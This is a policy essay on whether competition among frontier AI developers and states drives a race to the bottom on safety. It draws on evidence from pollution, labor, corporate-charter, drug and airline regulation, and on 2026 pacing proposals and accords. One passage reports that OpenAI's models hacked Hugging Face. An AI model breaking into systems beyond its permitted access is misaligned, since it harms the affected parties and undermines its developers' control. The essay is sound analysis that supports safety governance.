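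Disbelief is one of several things that could keep a shared loss from having this effect. In the extended model, the leader's safety depends on how much the *trailing* team fears disaster, because that team decides whether to undercut. If the leader puts *D* at 4 but its rival puts it at 0, safety stays at 0.2. This fits the race experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, in which participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

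Developers would also bear only part of the loss. A company can lose its own value and its staff's lives, but the public could lose many times more in a disaster, and the company's *D* includes only its own share. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The experts held developers and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks, but thought users and the public were most exposed to them. They gave competition between developers or states a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Assuming practical countermeasures, they no longer put the chance above 10%. These are judgments, not measured frequencies, but they suggest that many experts think policy can change the race.

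Finally, irreversible harm is worse than the harm in the original argument. After a banking crisis, governments can raise the standards that failed, but a large enough AI catastrophe may leave nobody able to do so. Smaller accidents can still serve as warnings, as they did in 2026, but only if they happen before the catastrophe.

### Why a small number of rivals cuts both ways

A handful of companies can negotiate more easily than fifty states can, and outsiders can inspect each company. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% when two developers race, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Judging by the number of rivals alone, a race to the bottom should be easier to prevent among frontier developers than among states.

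But a single holdout can do more damage. If one state in fifty relaxes its pollution rules, it attracts some factories, and the other states' rules still protect many people. In the Armstrong model, only the winner's safety level matters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly argues that companies willing to abandon safety may build superintelligence first, so the least cautious one may determine the outcome for everybody. Restraint by one company also achieves much less than a common rule. When one of Gan's three developers slows to the level that rule would set, the others cut their research only from 50% to 35% of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound all three.

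The outcome therefore depends heavily on how well developers can monitor each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two companies that would each rather stop if the other did. Both may race on until disaster if each learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, or if each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop. Faster monitoring usually helps, but when trust is moderate it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

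Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. But the teams in their model choose only once and can't respond to what they later see. If teams can respond, learning that a rival has kept a promise can give them a reason to keep their own.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

Developers had said for some time that they would slow down if others did. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach (both quoted in *Racing to Ruin*).

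The question became urgent in July, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused model training after the incident and that Altman said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development." Staff at several developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier." According to Fortune (2026), the letter said the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them.

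In September, Amodei proposed a three-part plan. First, developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check training as well as finished models. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, supported slowing down (Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, for the Associated Press).

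On September 29, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by its board. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan expects such an accord to reduce risk somewhat but not to slow the race, because each developer would gain as much as before by speeding up. If audits led the three developers in the model to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the developers did not respond to the extra safety by racing harder.

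Anthropic went further on November 30. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that the company adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. This gap fits a prisoner's dilemma, since Anthropic accepts a short delay alone but a much longer one if its rivals must wait too. Its share price rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

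Amodei believes competition can also raise standards, which he calls a "race to the top." When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). This resembles Winter's argument that investors would discipline states with bad company law. But Amodei's account comes from an interested party, and it covers only practices that recruits or customers can see.

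### Antitrust, China and control by a few firms

States that want to end a race can ask Congress for a national minimum, but companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without considering justifications. An article in Lawfare warns that a detailed agreement to pause could look like competitors agreeing when to bring products to market. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even useful cooperation on safety.

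Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a private agreement on speed, but it doesn't excuse inaction on everything else. Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. A law that limited every developer's speed would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves.

Competition with China is harder to restrain, because no legislature can bind both American and Chinese developers. The Trump administration has resisted a slowdown for fear of losing the American lead. Amodei ranked possible agreements from the easiest, a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, to the hardest, a general pause. He put a limit on how fast AI may improve itself near the hard end, although he thought it would mean giving up little strategic advantage. Sandra Wachter,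 a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Associated Press that the coordination a slowdown needs was "highly unrealistic" at present. If she is right, American developers could still slow down together, but only as far as they and their government were willing to let Chinese rivals catch up.

Other critics object to who would set the pace. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, said a few powerful companies from one country should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. A speed limit could protect the leader, which is a good reason for a public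 body to set it but doesn't show that the danger is invented. Having few rivals makes a deal easier to reach partly because so many people are left out of it.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies explicitly take rivals' conduct into account. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, and must announce the adjustment. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

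These policies let developers lower their standards in response to each other, but they don't prove that a race is under way. In Fudenberg and Koh's work on catastrophe, the threat of a return to racing can persuade a rival to keep to a slower pace, so a conditional promise may support cooperation if developers can see whether their rivals are keeping it. If they can't, a developer that only suspects its rivals of lowering their standards has an excuse to do the same.

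OpenAI has sometimes put caution first. It paused its training after the Hugging Face incident, and Huamani and Chan report that it said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic was still moving toward a share offering at the time, so competition doesn't always decide what a company does. But the pause followed a serious security breach, and delaying a share offering doesn't slow the development of models. A company would have more to lose by holding back a finished model that served its customers well and mainly endangered other people.

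## Deciding which evidence from other fields applies to AI

The main evidence against the race-to-the-bottom argument is a survey by Carruthers and Lamoreaux, who found that the two conditions for a race rarely hold. More often, each state or country makes rules that reflect its own politics, so the rules differ. When rules do become more alike, it is usually because governments imitate each other or deliberately harmonize their rules.

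Whether a finding that regulatory competition caused no race to the bottom is reassuring about AI depends on why no race occurred. If factories stayed put because moving was expensive, the finding applies to AI companies only to the extent that moving is expensive for them too.

### Pollution rules

American states enforce many federal pollution laws, some more strictly than others. In a race to the bottom, a state would cut enforcement when its competitors enforced less than it did, but wouldn't raise enforcement when they enforced more. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, tested this on air, water and hazardous waste enforcement from 1985 to 2000. States did respond to the states they competed with for investment, but by raising enforcement as well as cutting it. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, had found the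 race-to-the-bottom pattern in surface mining, where states adjusted their enforcement only if it was stricter than their competitors'.

Konisky and Woods later studied the question together. *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited* examined 35 years of mining and air pollution enforcement and found "robust evidence" of the lopsided pattern in both. For air pollution, at least, the longer record reversed Konisky's earlier result. The finding also weakens the general claim that races are rare, since the survey by Carruthers and Lamoreaux dates from 2016, before this study.

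Konisky (2007), in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, notes that pollution control usually costs firms little compared with their other production costs, although the cost matters in some industries. This may be one reason states don't race harder. He expected states with small or slow-growing economies, mobile industry or heavy pollution to be the most likely to race. He found modest evidence that states with small economies respond more to their competitors, but the other three traits didn't help explain states' behavior.

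These studies also describe states that operated under federal minimum standards. Swire argued that competition between states would probably cause significant failures if the federal government repealed those standards, and enforcement data collected while they were in force can't show whether he was right. The United States has no such minimum for frontier AI. If Congress set one but left enforcement to the states, the mining and air pollution results suggest that states could still compete by enforcing it weakly.

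### Labor standards

The labor study by Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, which found no race to the bottom, is more relevant to the AI debate than it first appears because it concerns competition for export markets. A government might weaken labor protections to help its exporters undercut foreign ones, even if no factories move.

That makes it relevant to the fear that a country's own AI companies will fall behind foreign ones. The result is some evidence that governments don't automatically weaken rules to help domestic firms keep up. But it doesn't show what stopped them, and a government may care far more about leading in AI than about its share of the clothing trade.

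Im and McLaren (2021) suggest why results might differ between fields. In their model, labor rights transfer income from foreign multinationals to local workers. The model does not generally predict a race in either direction, but if many similar countries could host the same companies, a small increase in labor rights in one country drives almost all of the companies away, and competition pushes those rights toward zero. By this reasoning, rules on data centers should be under more pressure than rules on frontier research, because many states could host a data center but few places have enough skilled researchers.

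### Company charters

Historians now doubt even the standard example of a race to the bottom, the New Jersey charter race. Lamoreaux, in *Antitrust Regulation*, calls it overstated, "to say the least," and argues that earlier accounts relied too heavily on a few Northeastern states that had given up antitrust enforcement by the early twentieth century. Some other states enforced their laws more vigorously at the time, particularly on the plains, where farmers and other opponents of big business were stronger. New York loosened its law in response to New Jersey, but Lamoreaux's work suggests that New York wasn't typical of the country.

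The law professors Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar went further in "The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law" (2002), which Magnuson (2020) cites in *The Race to the Middle*. They argued that states other than Delaware make little effort to attract public companies' charters. This is probably because most states had little to gain. The cost of moving can't explain it, because a charter is about the cheapest thing a company can move.

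In AI law too, governments would race only if they expected to benefit, even if companies could move easily. Some would benefit a great deal, as California's negotiations with OpenAI showed, so the charter evidence is less reassuring for the places that frontier developers might realistically choose. If Lamoreaux's pattern held for AI, the rules would be weakest where the industry is strongest. California only partly fits this pattern, because lobbying weakened its AI safety law but the state still passed one before New York and Illinois did.

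### Car emissions and large markets

Competition can also push standards up. In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel described a "ratcheting upward of regulatory standards," which became known as the California effect. Once carmakers had met California's strict emissions rules to keep selling in its large market, they had less reason to fight similar rules elsewhere, and other states adopted them. The Brussels effect applies the same reasoning to the EU.

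However, a large market isn't enough if a higher level of government can take away the power to regulate it. California needs a federal waiver to set its own emissions standards for cars. According to Legal Planet's *The Sting in the Tail of the Clean Air Act* (2026), Republicans were aiming mainly at the state's greenhouse gas standards but have also made it harder for California to get waivers for rules on smog and particulates. California's AI law needs no waiver, but a federal law that overrode state AI rules would similarly weaken the state's power to regulate.

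Antitrust law further supports the argument about markets. Fox (2000), in *Antitrust and Regulatory Federalism*, found only a "modest and marginal" race to the bottom, along with a race to the top. She saw little competition between antitrust systems as such. A likely reason is that antitrust law generally applies to conduct that affects a country's market, wherever the company is based, so a company can't escape it by moving. Nor can a company escape AI rules by moving if they apply to anyone who sells in a place.

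### Why states copy one another

Magnuson explains how competing states can end up with similar, moderate rules. A state that copies an established rule can see how it has worked elsewhere. Companies prefer rules they already know, and matching rules make it easier to do business across state lines. A state with mainstream rules is also less likely to provoke federal intervention.

New York's amendments, which brought its AI law closer to California's, fit this account well. The last of Magnuson's reasons seems especially relevant, since the Trump administration has threatened states whose AI laws it considers onerous. But Illinois added independent audits, so states can resist the pull toward the middle.

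A race to the middle also has drawbacks. Magnuson warns that a mediocre rule can crowd out a better one because many states have already adopted it, and that copying discourages experiments. If most states settle on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, legislators may find it hard to ask for much more, even though no state has lowered a standard.

### Which reasons carry over

The table lists the likely reasons standards held in other fields. The second column covers governments' AI rules, and the third covers the safety work developers do by choice.

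| Why standards held | AI law | Developers' safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Moving was expensive | Partly applies, since staff and data centers are hard to move but model weights aren't | Irrelevant, because a developer can cut testing without moving |
| Firms wanted to sell in a large, strict market | Applies to models sold there, but not to those used only internally | Applies only to work the rules require |
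| Governments had little to gain | Doubtful where an AI company would bring large investment | Irrelevant |
| Compliance was cheap | Mostly applies to the US state laws, which resemble existing practice | Doubtful, because safety work uses time and computing power that could go into faster development |
| The harm was local | Doesn't apply to the worst harms | Doesn't apply, because outsiders would bear most of the loss |
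| Mistakes could be corrected | Applies to many harms, but not to a catastrophe | Same |

Studies of why factories did not relocate can help show whether California can regulate AI, but not whether a developer there will skip safety tests.

### Rules that nobody adopts

Most of these studies track existing rules or how strictly governments enforce them. They can't detect regulatory chill, in which legislators never propose a rule because they fear losing business. Regulatory chill matters more in AI than in older fields because there are still few standards to lower. A country with no AI safety law has none to weaken, so competition would show up as a delayed bill, as in Britain, or as no bill at all. The title of Porter's 1999 article on pollution standards, which the *International AI Safety Report* cites, raises a similar possibility, that standards are "stuck at the bottom" rather than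 racing there.

Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, measured something close to regulatory chill. Many American states have passed "No More Stringent" laws, which stop their environmental agencies from regulating pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Such a law can leave every current limit in place while ruling out stricter ones later. Woods found that competition helped spread these laws, as states responded both to their immediate neighbors' policies and to cost competition with a wider group of states that had similar economies.

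Regulatory chill can be common even if companies rarely move, because legislators may give in to threats to leave that they can't recognize as bluffs. At a 2008 conference, Barney Frank, a congressman who later helped to draft a major banking reform, described how effectively businesses fought proposed rules by claiming they would have to leave. Lamoreaux asked whether he and his colleagues had any way to assess those threats, and Frank said they needed scholars' help with that kind of question. Her survey with Carruthers began with that exchange, and they were surprised by how seldom companies had moved.

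### Why drug companies don't race to the bottom

Product safety is a closer comparison for AI developers than competition between governments, because companies in many industries also gain by reaching the market first. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked why drug companies, for example, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, industry standards, liability and market pressure make companies in established industries pay for more of the harm they cause.

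On this account, drug companies are careful largely because being careless would cost them money. Their record is therefore evidence that rules and liability work, and little reason to expect the same care from an industry without them.

Askell and colleagues expected the pressures that push companies to make safe products to be weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and even developers and regulators struggle to measure it. Many of the people harmed may never have bought the product. A disaster could also cost more than a company or its insurer could pay, which would weaken the threat of a lawsuit. Governments have since passed AI laws, but none of the three American state laws requires a regulator to approve a model before its release, whereas drug law requires such approval for medicines.

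If AI companies can relocate easily, national regulation might lead governments to compete for them by weakening their rules. This concern seems less serious for rules that apply to every company selling in a country, wherever it is based. A race on safety also depends on at least a moderate advantage in coming first, and companies that enter a market later can sometimes do better because they can learn from the leader's research.

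Competition doesn't always reduce safety, even in theory. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several companies that build competing products on one provider's language model. Competition generally leads these companies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The provider may still invest too little, because it isn't fully paid for the value its safety work creates. Frontier developers are often in the provider's position, so competition between the companies that use their models may not make the models themselves safe.

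Regulation and liability don't prevent every failure, either. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points to Ford, which was losing sales to imported cars in the 1960s, and to Boeing, whose MCAS flight-control system was a product of rivalry and time pressure. Both companies operated in established industries with safety rules. These examples show that competition can contribute to disasters, but they don't show how often it does, since they were chosen because disasters happened.

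### Airline safety under competition

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 describes its airline example as coming from early commercial aviation. Its source is a review by the economist Nancy Rose, but the working-paper version of that review, *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), mainly covers American airlines between 1955 and 1990. That period includes a useful test, because the United States deregulated airlines in 1978 and competition on fares increased.

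Flying continued to get safer after airline deregulation. The accident rate per million flights was 54% lower in the decade after deregulation than in the decade before. Among established airlines, accidents that began with equipment failure, which skimping on maintenance should have made more common, fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Accident rates had already been falling for decades, and deregulation made no clear difference to the trend.

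In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Rose studied 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents. An operating margin 5 percentage points higher (10% instead of 5%, for example) was associated with about 5% fewer accidents the following year and over 15% fewer fatal ones. The link was strongest among small and mid-size carriers and may not exist among the largest. This is a correlation, but it suggests that financial pressure can reduce safety even when an industry is getting safer overall. If AI is similar, we should worry most about financially struggling developers.

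Airline safety held up under strong competition, but this reassuring result is harder to apply to AI. Deregulation freed airlines to compete on fares but left the safety rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in place. Those rules seem to have greatly improved safety. After the FAA tightened its requirements for small commuter airlines in 1978, their passenger fatality rate fell by more than half. Frontier AI developers have no comparable regulator, so we can't assume that safety would hold up as well under strong competition in AI.

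Market pressure alone was fairly weak. Rose reports that an airline's shares fell about 1.3% on average on the first trading day after a fatal crash with passengers aboard. After a DC-10 crashed in 1989, about a third of travelers in one sample avoided that model for two weeks, but bookings had nearly recovered within eight weeks. But after a DC-10 crash in 1979, shares in the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, fell about 10% in four days, then another 10% when the FAA grounded the plane.

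*The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* summarizes a more optimistic study, which found little evidence that competition would override safety as aviation adopts automation. One reason the study gives is that one airline's failure damages confidence in the whole industry. But the 1979 DC-10 crash didn't hurt the shares of airlines that flew no DC-10s. If investors and customers can distinguish between AI companies in the same way, a careful developer has less to fear from a careless rival's accident and less reason to press that rival to improve.

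### The lack of direct evidence on AI developers

Later work hasn't supplied the direct studies of safety investment that the 2025 Safety Report found lacking. In July 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* still described direct evidence as limited. Its own evidence comes from 338 people playing a game. The researchers had predicted that players would choose safe development more often when unsafe development carried a greater risk of a setback, but raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The finding that players respond to their rivals came only from later, exploratory analyses, so it is more tentative, although it held up in several statistical models.

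The failed prediction is a reason not to assume that developers will be careful because they are in danger themselves. But the players risked a setback in a game, and a company facing its own destruction might behave differently.

Other recent work relies on theory or indirect signs. Gan discusses several 2026 models of AI competition. In one, splitting the industry's resources among more developers shifts them toward speed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that competition is already driving a race to the bottom, because AI companies largely seem to be putting off dealing with catastrophic risks. Even if they are, that doesn't show that competition is the cause, since a monopoly might also spend too little on preventing harm to others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) more cautiously argues that competition can make AI less safe, but that its effects have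 to be established in each setting.

A better test would follow the method Konisky and Woods used for states. Researchers would need several years of data on how long each developer tests its models and how much computing power it uses for safety work. They could then check whether developers cut this work when rivals do less of it, and whether they fail to increase it when rivals do more. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could collect some of this data, if the companies let them publish the results.
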